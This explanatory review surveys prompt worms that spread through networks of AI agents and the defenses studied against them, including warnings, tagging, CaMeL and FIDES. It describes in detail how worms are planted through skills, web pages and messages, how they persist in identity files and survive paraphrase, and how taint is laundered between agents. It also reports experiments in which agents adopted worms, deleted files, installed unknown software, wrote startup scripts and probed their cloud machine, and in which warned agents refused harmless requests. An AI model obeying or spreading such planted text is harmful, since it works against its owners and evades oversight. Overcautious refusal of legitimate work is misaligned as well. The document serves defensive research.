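# Containing and immunizing against prompt worms in networks of AI agents

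## How prompt worms spread and where they can be stopped

A prompt worm is text that induces an AI agent to adopt it and send it, or an equivalent, to other agents, which then do the same. It spreads through the agents' ordinary work of reading messages, keeping notes and replying, so an attacker does not have to break into any computer. Researchers have built several in closed test environments, including Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants. They have also proposed many ways to stop these worms, which are easier to judge once you know how an infection passes between agents.

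An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The software turns parts of the model's text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page, saving a file or posting a message, and feeds the results back so the model can pick the next step. One widely used example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines. Its agents can run shell commands, operate a browser and exchange messages on more than fifty platforms. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites project telemetry that counted over 40,000 active copies in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent takes its standing instructions from plain text files in its workspace, and it can edit those files itself.

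### One stream for instructions and data

A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), including the owner's standing instructions, the agent's own notes, a web page it has fetched and a stranger's chat message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A programmer can send a database the command and the customer's input separately, and the database engine will then never run the input as a command. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the system may treat that line as an order.

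Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a system is supposed to treat as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix it, though he infers this from how models work, not from measurements. He grants that some techniques, such as marking which text is data, make an injection less likely to succeed. That may be enough protection against a single email, but it is less reassuring against a prompt worm, which gets another try with every agent it reaches.

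A prompt worm is a prompt injection that includes instructions to pass it on. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that injection has become only the entry point of a longer attack, which they divide into seven stages. Two of the stages make a worm possible: persistence, where the planted text survives in the system's memory, and lateral movement, where it spreads to other systems or users. They conclude that defenders should try to block the attack at every stage instead of relying only on keeping the injection out.

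Prompt worms differ from malware that uses a model to work out how to break into each new computer, as described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They also differ from models that copy their own weights onto hacked machines, as happened in the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). News reports blur these distinctions. When Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models might soon clone themselves across household devices, CBS News ran the headline *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

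### The infection cycle

Suppose several agents share a chat channel and one of them carries a worm. That agent posts a message, and the others read it because reading the channel is part of their job. The attacker needs no access to their machines, only the ability to put text where an agent would read it. A defender can stop the spread at this point by separating instructions from data. Software outside the model can label each piece of text with its source and treat anything from an untrusted source as tainted.

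Next an agent has to **adopt** the text, acting on it as if it were a legitimate order. Zhang and colleagues examined the reasoning of agents that did so and found that they had concluded a colleague was asking for a routine configuration change. The reasoning showed nothing like a conventional jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safety training). *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies worms that rely almost entirely on this step. These worms are ideas or goals that one agent persuades another to hold, in any wording, whereas Morris II relied on a shared store that kept incoming text verbatim. In the study, harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with no task of their own were more susceptible. Defenses at this step try to make the agent itself refuse, through training or warnings.

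A model's working context disappears at the end of a session, so a worm that an agent has adopted survives only if the agent also **writes** it to persistent memory, meaning any file or store that the agent reloads later, such as its identity file, configuration, notes, or task list. Defenders can lock those files or check what goes into them. They can also run the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes never reach the real files.

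At the next session the software **reloads** the files, and the worm, which arrived as a chat message from a peer, returns in a stronger position as part of the agent's own configuration. Zha and Wang (2026) attacked three open-source agent frameworks in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, and they regard the reload as the dangerous moment, though security engineers usually worry about who can write to a file. They point out that a tainted file does harm when its contents re-enter the model's context and the agent still has the power to act on them. It does nothing while it sits on the disk, or while a checking program reads it and reports only an error code. Many agents also wake on a timer to look at their task list, so the reload needs no human. Defenses at this stage refuse to load tainted files into a model that holds risky powers, or restore the memory from a clean copy.

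Finally, the agent **sends** the text on, and the cycle starts again in any agent that reads it. Each transmission is called a hop. Defenders can limit how many messages an agent sends, require approval for them, or compare them with what the agent recently received, since a worm's outgoing text must somewhat resemble the text that came in. They can also quarantine a suspected agent, cutting it off from the others while they examine it.

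These cuts have different effects, as a small experiment by Zha and Wang shows. They turned off permissions one at a time in one framework. An agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected across sessions but infected no others. An agent that couldn't write files lost the infection when the session ended but could still pass it on before then. Only removing both permissions stopped both persistence and spread, and an agent with neither is not much use. They report yes-or-no outcomes with no count of trials, so the result illustrates the mechanism without measuring it. Still, it shows why the owner of one agent, who wants the infection gone from its files, might choose a different defense from the operator of a thousand, who can tolerate a few infected agents if they don't infect others.

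A worm's payload is anything it makes its host do besides spread, such as collecting passwords or using up computing time. Even after a safety filter blocks the payload, the agent may keep infecting others. Such an agent is a silent carrier, and its owner sees no damage and so has no reason to look for an infection.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists summarise an outbreak with the reproduction number, which also works for agents. Here it is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before someone cleans it.

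If an infected agent's messages reach five others before its owner notices, and two in five of those readers adopt the worm, each infected agent infects two more on average. The reproduction number is then 2. One infection leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth generation has about a thousand. A defense can end the outbreak without blocking every infection. If it cuts adoption to one in ten, each infected agent infects half an agent on average. A hundred infected agents then infect about fifty, those infect about twenty-five, and the outbreak ends after roughly a hundred further infections.

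Faster cleaning would do as well. If adoption stays at two in five but the owner steps in after the message has reached one reader instead of five, the reproduction number is 0.4. This is why a weak defense can be worth having, and also why its value depends on how many contacts an agent has. (The figure that Zhang and colleagues label R0 in their epidemic projection is something else. It counts new infections per round of interaction, not over the whole time an agent stays infected, so it cannot be read directly against the threshold of one when infections last many rounds.)

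### The AgentWorm testbed

Much of what is known about stopping prompt worms in realistic agents comes from AgentWorm, originally called ClawWorm. Zhang and colleagues ran several OpenClaw agents with unmodified source code on one machine. The agents shared no files and could communicate only through a relay that stood in for a chat service. The researchers scripted the first agent's infection and left any further spread to the agents, allowing up to three attempts per target and up to eight conversational turns per attempt.

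The experiment covered three routes of infection. An infected agent could share a link to a web page that carried the worm, recommend a skill (an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace), or send the worm's text directly in a message. Each route was tested with three payloads: gathering information about the host computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from an address that the attacker controls. There were 50 trials for every combination of route, payload and model, or 2,250 in total across five models.

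A trial counted as a success only if the worm persisted, ran and spread. To test persistence, the researchers searched the target's configuration file for the worm after the conversation. They then restarted the agent and checked the disk for traces that the payload had run. To test spread, they gave the agent a harmless request in a new channel and checked whether its reply contained the worm. The worm passed all three tests in 63% of trials.

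| Model | Persisted | Ran | Spread | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The 63% figure excludes cases where the worm spread without running its payload. Averaging the column for spread gives about 73%, which is more relevant to containing an outbreak. The gap is clearest for Kimi-K2.5, which often refused to run the payload after a restart. It spread the worm more often than it ran the payload, so some of its agents must have passed the worm on without running the payload.

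The worm succeeded in 82% of trials when it spread through a skill, 55% through a direct message and 51% through a web page, a larger difference than one might expect from models that had all gone through safety training. With GLM-5, it succeeded in 39% of trials for both web pages and messages, but 90% for skills. These agents routinely install add-ons such as skills, and whatever made GLM-5 resist strangers' messages did not carry over to installing them. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. On the first attempt it ranged from 22% for Kimi-K2.5 to 62% for Minimax-M2.5; with up to three attempts, it ranged from 40% to 84%.

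In a separate set of 90 trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times, and in all 90 the worm's text was still in the agent's configuration file after the fifth restart. An infection in this setting lasts until something outside the agent removes it, and the reproduction number depends on how soon that happens.

The vulnerability does not seem limited to OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework with its own security scanner, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. They acknowledge that their test channel was quieter than a real one, and they expect the worm to spread more slowly outside the laboratory, where human chatter would dilute its message and a person might notice an odd request.

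### Why some worms fade over several hops

An attack that works once may not work five times in a row. Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains, 30 for each route, and followed each one for up to five hops.

| Route | Average chain length | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 | 74% |

Chains that used a skill came close to the experiment's cap of five hops. Chains that relied on a direct message did worst, even though the direct message had been the best route for a single infection, at 96%, on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model.

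A worm stays intact when it spreads through a web page or a skill, because the infected agent passes on only a pointer and the next agent fetches the same stored file that every earlier agent fetched. With a direct message, the model has to rewrite the worm at every hop, and models paraphrase. The instructions grew vaguer and less authoritative with each rewrite, until what began as an order from a coordinator read like a suggestion from a peer. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw a similar weakness in worms made of ideas. In a team of six coding agents, worms that spread well when the first infected agent could message everyone mostly failed when they had to go through one intermediary.

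Defenders can't count on a worm fading as agents summarise and paraphrase its text. Zha and Wang optimised worm text to survive this, and they report that it kept its instructions to persist and spread better than ordinary worm text did. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown, but their worms completed three hops in each of the three frameworks they tested, and three hops across different frameworks through a shared messaging channel. Fading probably protects against carelessly written worms. It is more useful to defenders that some worms spread from a stored file, because taking down that one malicious page or package removes the source of every later infection. A worm that agents rewrite for themselves has no single source to remove and no fixed wording for a filter to match.

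### Three positions on defense

People who work on these defenses disagree about where to put most of the effort. Some want to make each agent resistant, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave near-total immunity to their worms. Others want to enforce limits outside the model. David C argues that a model will always be open to confusion, so ordinary software should constrain what a confused model can do. Zha and Wang agree, because their worm used only permissions the agents already had. A third approach is to accept that some agents will be infected and try to push the reproduction number below one by isolating infected agents, protecting those with the most contacts, or releasing cure content that displaces the worm. This approach depends least on each agent's own resistance and requires the most work from whoever runs the network.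 Cleanup alone may not be enough. In a projection by Zhang and colleagues with five contacts per agent, the worm stayed in circulation even when operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every round.

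## Making each agent resist infection

A prompt worm spreads only when agents follow its instructions, so one place to stop it is the agent's own judgement. An agent's owner can add a warning to its standing instructions in a minute or two, without new software or permission from whoever runs the network, and the agent keeps all its tools. Removing an agent's permissions, as Zha and Wang did, is far more disruptive, so it makes sense to try a warning first if it works nearly as well.

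Papadopoulos and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents can be made to resist infection. They watched worms made of ideas and instructions spread in two settings, then added a short warning.

### Six agents on a coding project

In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared software project. They took tasks from a common queue, worked in the same sandbox and could send each other private messages. One agent carried the worm from the start. Its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives first) contained an idea and a drive to spread it. This agent could only send messages. Every agent ran for 30 turns.

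The researchers tried four kinds of idea: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over humans. A language model rewrote a pool of candidate prompts over several generations, and the researchers kept the ones that spread best.

It is hard to tell whether an agent has adopted an idea or is only being polite about it, so at the end of each run the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one more turn to write in their memory files. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant its notes openly argued for the idea. This measure only works if the agent keeps notes. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to escape the AI-welfare worm, apparently because it failed to write to its memory file.

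The AI-dominance worm spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideas spread in nearly every model. Infected Gemini agents dropped their coding tasks, and some wrote startup scripts to preserve the idea. In one of 20 trials, they began probing the cloud machine they were running on.

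These results come from the layout in which the first carrier could message all five teammates. The researchers had also evolved the prompts on that layout, which may partly explain why the worms mostly failed when they had to go through an intermediary. Worms evolved to spread through intermediaries might do better.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second setting was a chain, meant to resemble a large network of strangers. Two agents met, had ten turns each to talk and act, and then lost their context. Each had its own sandbox with a notes file and an identity file. The software loaded the identity file into the system prompt at every start, as OpenClaw does. A worm could reach a third agent only if the second had saved it. The researchers paired each infected agent with fresh ones, counted how many of the fresh agents caught the worm, and repeated this for each hop.

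The worms' content changed as they spread. After several hops, a worm about American dominance had become a message about the processor and operating system that the agents ran on. It was still spreading but had lost its original purpose. Worms that included an instruction to copy the text exactly kept their content much better.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built four worms that carried an action instead of an idea. One left a cryptocurrency advertisement in a text file, and another secretly changed how the agent's programming tools labelled files. A third deleted files from the user's home directory, and the fourth installed software from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their infection rates stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. In a separate test, all four were still spreading after 20 hops.

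The worm spread much more often when an agent saved it in its identity file. About 88% of infected agents did so, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% saved it in an ordinary file and infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings. Most of those failures happened because the carrier had nothing about the worm in its system prompt, so it overlooked or ignored the file and never tried to spread the worm.

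Resistance again varied by model, but the ranking changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent, which started with the worm in its identity file, deleted the worm and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when it started with a blank identity. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI dominance in the coding team, caught the action worms about as easily as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can evidently refuse an extreme ideology and still accept a harmful instruction that looks like housekeeping.

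Agents with a blank identity also caught the worms more often. Coding tasks slowed the spread, but mainly by distracting infected agents, which turned to their unfinished projects instead of passing the worm on. Agents were warier when their instructions described the meeting as part of a social network.

### A paragraph of warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added one paragraph to the end of the default identity file, using their first version without tuning it. The paragraph tells the agent that a fair number of agents have caught mind viruses, defined as "patterns of thought or goals that attempt to spread themselves", and that it should recognise these, avoid adopting them and help stop their spread. It ends with a test the agent can apply, which is that any request to carry out an action and also pass it along to other agents counts as a mind virus, and the agent should refuse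 it.

With this paragraph, the action worms stopped spreading along the chain. The warned agent often persuaded the carrier to remove the worm from its own identity file, which is an early hint that cures could spread by themselves.

Existing worms are an easy test for a new defense, so the researchers let the worms adapt. They reran the evolution for each of the four actions against warned agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the model that rewrote the worms could read the failed conversations. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, no worm had travelled beyond one hop, and most couldn't persuade even the first agent. One candidate managed a single hop about 5% of the time. In a few cases a warned agent did the reverse of a silent carrier, carrying out the action but refusing to pass the worm on, which harms the agent's owner but stops the worm from spreading further.

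The researchers' explanation is that a worm survived in their chain only if it contained a clear, prominent instruction for each agent to pass it on. An agent that looks for that instruction can therefore spot any worm capable of spreading. If an attacker makes the instruction less prominent, agents will fail to pass the worm on.

This is a good argument, but the experiment leaves gaps. Papadopoulos and colleagues concede that a jailbreak might persuade a model to ignore its system prompt, including the warning. The model that rewrote their evolving worms was unlikely to produce one, because it had no collection of proven jailbreaks to draw on. The experiment also didn't measure how well warned agents did their ordinary work. That matters because people also delegate by saying "do this and tell the others", so a warned agent in a company might refuse a genuine request both to change a setting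 and to let its colleagues know.

Some evidence suggests that worms of this kind spread poorly outside the laboratory even without a warning. The researchers searched posts up to March 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 designed to spread themselves. In nearly every case, a few automated accounts did most of the posting, and the other agents stopped soon after those accounts did. The researchers also tried to evolve worms for a private copy of the site, and none that relied on persuasion infected a second agent. They had some success only with an install script that overwrote the agent's identity file. A warning helps against such a script only if it stops the agent from running it.

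### Telling agents who wrote a message

Another easy measure is to tell an agent who sent each message it reads. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied teams in which each agent passes its output to the next. The first agent reads an email, a PDF or a web page, and the later ones summarise, edit and write. The researchers planted a self-copying prompt in the first document. For most threats, an attack succeeded if the last agent gave the user the attacker's content, such as a scam, without revealing the worm. For data theft, the infected agents had to find private data and write code to send it out.

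The LLM Tagging defense puts an agent's name in front of everything the agent writes, so that the next agent can tell another agent's output from the user's request. An agent may still follow an instruction it recognizes as another agent's, and tagging alone lowered attack success by only 5%.

Lee and Tiwari then combined tags with defenses that others had designed for single agents. One of these, marking, adds a special symbol to text from other agents. It stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted the attack to it. Marking and tags together stopped them all. Another defense, a rule against modifying the user's instructions, reduced the attack success rate to 3% when combined with tags. Repeating the user's instructions before and after each agent's output stopped almost no attacks by itself, but with tags only 16% succeeded.

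This is probably because a tag identifies the text to distrust, while the other defense specifies how the agent should handle it. The results from the chain that Papadopoulos and colleagues built fit this explanation. Its software already labelled each message with the sender's name, but the worms spread until the researchers added a rule about what to refuse.

Lee and Tiwari tested tagging against handwritten attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they expect automatically generated attacks to do better. Tags also work only if the model reads and acts on them, unlike labels that software outside the model enforces.

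A more capable model was no substitute for these defenses. GPT-4o ignored 66% of the attacks that failed against it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored only 9%, because most attacks on it failed through confusion and errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo was still more resistant overall, because GPT-4o, though good at detecting the worm, was also good at copying it once infected.

### Safety instructions and false memories

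Resistance can make an agent less useful. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured by how much. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs, from reading the literature to operating a robot. After work began, one agent received a malicious order to prepare a dangerous mixture and tell the others. The attack succeeded if the robot followed the order and blew up the laboratory. Agents mostly reworded the order as they passed it along. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defense on each of five OpenAI models.

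One study compared a safety instruction in the system prompt with a "vaccine", a false memory placed at the start of the agent's history. In one vaccine, the agent remembers receiving an order to send the laboratory's microscopes to an unfamiliar address and treating it as suspicious. Both defenses had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses or stays on guard, and an active version, in which it also alerts the other agents. Neither defense mentioned the attack being tested.

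To measure the cost, the researchers gave agents some unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted. These are the averages across the five models:

| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

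Instructions made the agents safer but much less helpful. On the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, they prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests accepted fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and 17% with the active one. Vaccines did not measurably reduce helpfulness on average. The active vaccine also prevented the most explosions, although its lead over the instructions is too small to be meaningful given the number of runs.

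The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo the instructions seemed to backfire, and the share of runs without an explosion fell from 86% to 72% with the passive vaccine and to 67% with the active one. On GPT-4o mini the passive vaccine had no effect, while the active one raised that share from 50% to 86%. An owner can't assume that a warning will work the same way on a different model.

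Warnings probably disrupt ordinary work less than the table suggests, because all six harmless requests concerned poisons, pollution or radiation, which gave a cautious agent some reason to hesitate. Even so, the figures weaken the claim that a warning leaves an agent's abilities intact. The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues used is also an active instruction, and the main gap in their case is that they don't report its effect on cooperation. A false memory of refusing a worm might convey the same message while reducing cooperation less. It would first need testing over longer periods, because each simulation by Peigné and colleagues covered a single task, and an agent in real use accumulates weeks of other memories.

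### Training models to rank instructions

A developer can also train a model to resist infection. StruQ, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, gives a model separate slots for the user's instruction and for data, and trains it to ignore instructions in the data slot. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI proposed a broader version called the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over text from web pages and tools. Lee and Tiwari point out that methods like StruQ need access to the model itself, so customers of a closed model depend on its developer to apply them.

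Ranking works only if the software puts each text in the right slot. In the chain of forgetful agents, messages from other agents arrived in the user's slot, so a model that ranked perfectly would have given them its owner's authority. A reload makes this worse, because a worm in the identity file enters through the system prompt, which ranks highest, and a model trained to trust that slot would be more likely to obey it.

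Some newer models seem to have learned to treat self-spreading instructions as harmful, which is more useful than learning a ranking. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when the instructions were in its own system prompt, as though it were always given the warning. They tried to evolve worms against it, including some with harmless actions, and failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar reasons when it refused. But the action worms infected GPT-5.4 fairly easily, even though it is also recent and capable, so owners can't count on a new model to have this resistance.

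### Why rules did less against AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues also tested written defenses against AgentWorm, based on rules the community already used. Three levels of rules lowered the worm's success rate from a reported 65% to 55%, 53% and 37%. If an infected agent reaches five others before anyone cleans it, then at 37% it infects about 1.9 of them on average, and the outbreak keeps growing. With five contacts, the success rate would have to fall below 20% for the outbreak to die out.

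One team's warning paragraph stopped its worms almost completely, while another team's rules cut success by less than half. Part of the reason may be that AgentWorm looks like a routine configuration change, whereas a message about AI dominance looks odd straight away. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the warning also stopped the action worms in the chain that posed as standard procedures and asked agents to edit a file that loads at startup.

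The route of infection probably matters more. In the chain, a worm always arrived as a message from another agent, with a request to do something and pass it on, which is what the warning describes. AgentWorm could also arrive in a web page or a skill. An agent installing a skill normally follows setup steps, and it may not apply a warning about other agents' requests to those steps. That would fit the result for GLM-5, which resisted worms in messages far better than worms in skills.

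AgentWorm also got up to three attempts at each agent. If a defensive rule lets one attempt in five succeed, and the attempts are independent, about 49% of agents catch the worm within three attempts. Once the worm is in an agent's configuration file, the rule is only one of two conflicting standing instructions.

The two teams also used largely different models. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and let worms adapt to the warning only on Haiku. Zhang and colleagues used models from Minimax, DeepSeek and others whose resistance already varied widely before anyone added a rule. In the chemistry laboratory, the same instruction helped some models and harmed another, so the choice of model could explain much of the gap.

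A simple, direct test would be to add the warning paragraph to the agents on the AgentWorm testbed and run the same trials. Without that result, it is still reasonable for an owner to add the paragraph, since doing so takes so little effort, but the owner shouldn't rely on it to protect an agent that installs add-ons from strangers.

### Worms without instructions

These defenses mostly work by helping an agent notice an order that it shouldn't follow. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker et al., 2026) studies a kind of spread that involves no such order. An infected agent has a bias, such as a preference for a particular animal, and passes it on through harmless conversation that contains carefully chosen words, without either agent noticing. The effect draws on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them.

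The warning probably wouldn't stop this kind of worm, because nobody asks the agent to do anything or pass anything on. A tag would only identify the sender of an innocent-looking message, and training a model to rank instructions wouldn't help because the message contains none. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that such a worm might get past even Claude Sonnet 4.6.

They also give a reason to doubt that it would travel far. In their chain, a worm without clear instructions to spread soon died out, because agents lost their context after every meeting and had saved nothing that would make them keep spreading it. A bias that exists only in a conversation would be lost in the same way. Agents that talk to each other for a long time without a reset are probably the most exposed to it.

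## Separating instructions from data and tracking where text came from

A warning, a sender's tag and a trained ranking of instructions all stop working once a message gets the model to ignore them. People who want limits outside the model assume this will eventually happen, so they focus on what a compromised agent could do next. In their designs, ordinary software allows or blocks each action based on where the text behind it came from, so a worm gains little by manipulating the model.

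Some evidence supports this pessimism. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and others whose attacks beat a combination of StruQ and the instruction hierarchy every time, and were about as successful against twelve other defenses that rely on a model's judgement. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that assumes the model has already been fooled. The testers insert the attacker's tool call themselves and see whether the surrounding software blocks it.

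### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the owner's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text and can summarize it or pick out a date, but has no tools. The privileged model refers to an email by a variable name, and the software fills in the contents when a tool needs them.

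A worm in the email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary or copy the worm into the summary. But that model can't save anything to memory or send a message, so the infection cycle stops there unless something else passes the summary on.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this idea with CaMeL, a system in which the privileged model writes the whole plan before any outside text arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes the mechanism and extends it to teams of agents.

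1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarize them and emails the result.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps the notes in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. The interpreter records what each value came from, so the summary counts as derived from the notes.
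4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

The notes cannot add a step to the program, but they can influence which of its existing branches runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if the program emails Ann when the notes mention a deadline and Ben otherwise, an attacker can direct the email to Ann by adding a fake deadline to the notes.

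This protection makes the agent less flexible. The privileged model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, so someone must document the exact format of every result in advance. It also can't plan a task like "do what this email asks", because the steps are in the email.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task success vary. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in a team its own CaMeL and ran 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Other researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026)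 reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies switched on, about half its rate without them. These tests differ in tasks and setup, so they give only a range.

*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies a gap in CaMeL's taint tracking. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again, but the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that does the checking, so each new attempt starts with no taint even though it depends on error messages from the previous one.

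### How FIDES labels text and blocks actions

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, in which the planner chooses each step as it goes, like an ordinary agent. The software around the planner keeps two labels on every value, an integrity label for whether the value is trusted and a confidentiality label for who may read it.

When the agent combines values, the software combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔. For integrity, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read a value, and the join keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

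The planner's conversation has labels too. If the planner reads an untrusted email, its conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call it proposes from then on. To prevent this, FIDES uses variables to hide results that would taint the conversation. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it or ask a quarantined model about its contents. It can also open the variable, which taints the conversation.

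Before each tool call, the software applies the policy for that tool. One basic rule allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision and its details came from trusted text. Another allows information to go only to people permitted to read it. A policy for messages can be more lenient, so that the decision to send and the recipient must come from trusted text but the body can contain untrusted text.

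Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defense, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21, and with them on it allowed none. Even with no attack under way, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
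| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the model struggled to use the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used them better. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

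The perfect security score should be interpreted cautiously because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo plants attacks. This made their labels correct by construction, but someone labeling a real mailbox wouldn't know in advance where attacks would appear. The attacks were also ordinary prompt injections, not worms. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted some additional attacks as successful, but the researchers excluded them after inspection. These included Slack messages that the policy permitted because they contained no links and revealed nothing confidential. Such messages are of little use for stealing data, but they may be enough for a worm to spread to another agent.

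### How taint gets lost between agents

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough to protect the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others), a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing the job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

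The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their original plans. The orchestrator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats any such request as the user's own words. That planner wrote a new program that included the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text became trusted just by passing from one agent to another. They prove that this laundering can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted text, as long as users can ask the agents to pass results along. A prompt worm needs the same kind of failure at every hop to spread.

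The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving planner.

The test used a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered task success, and the stricter messages lowered it by another 3.2 points.

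The 0.2% figure probably understates the danger of laundering by a worm, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents, whereas someone writing a worm would aim for the boundary. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs did so by laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed against it.

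Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent has one parent that acts as its user, but the OpenClaw agents on the AgentWorm testbed were peers. Multi-CaMeL could be extended to peers by treating every peer's message as data. This should stop a worm that arrives as a direct message, but it would also stop an agent from acting on a peer's request for help.

### Keeping the label on rewritten text

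A provenance label on a message has to record where the text came from, whether that source is trusted, and who may read the text. It also has to reach the receiving agent in a form that the agent's software will enforce. If the receiver ignores the label, the result is the same as in the job-applicant experiment, however carefully the sender tracked the text. A sender that can't rely on the receiver's software has to withhold tainted text.

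Agents rarely pass text on word for word, and Zha and Wang's worms survived summarizing, so a summary of untrusted text must also be labeled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a model an open problem. For now, a model's output has to take the labels of everything the model read. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), code that the agent can't influence registers each summary or paraphrase as a new record with the combined labels of its sources. These labels don't depend on the text looking suspicious, so in principle they would also cover the innocent-looking messages that pass a bias between agents.

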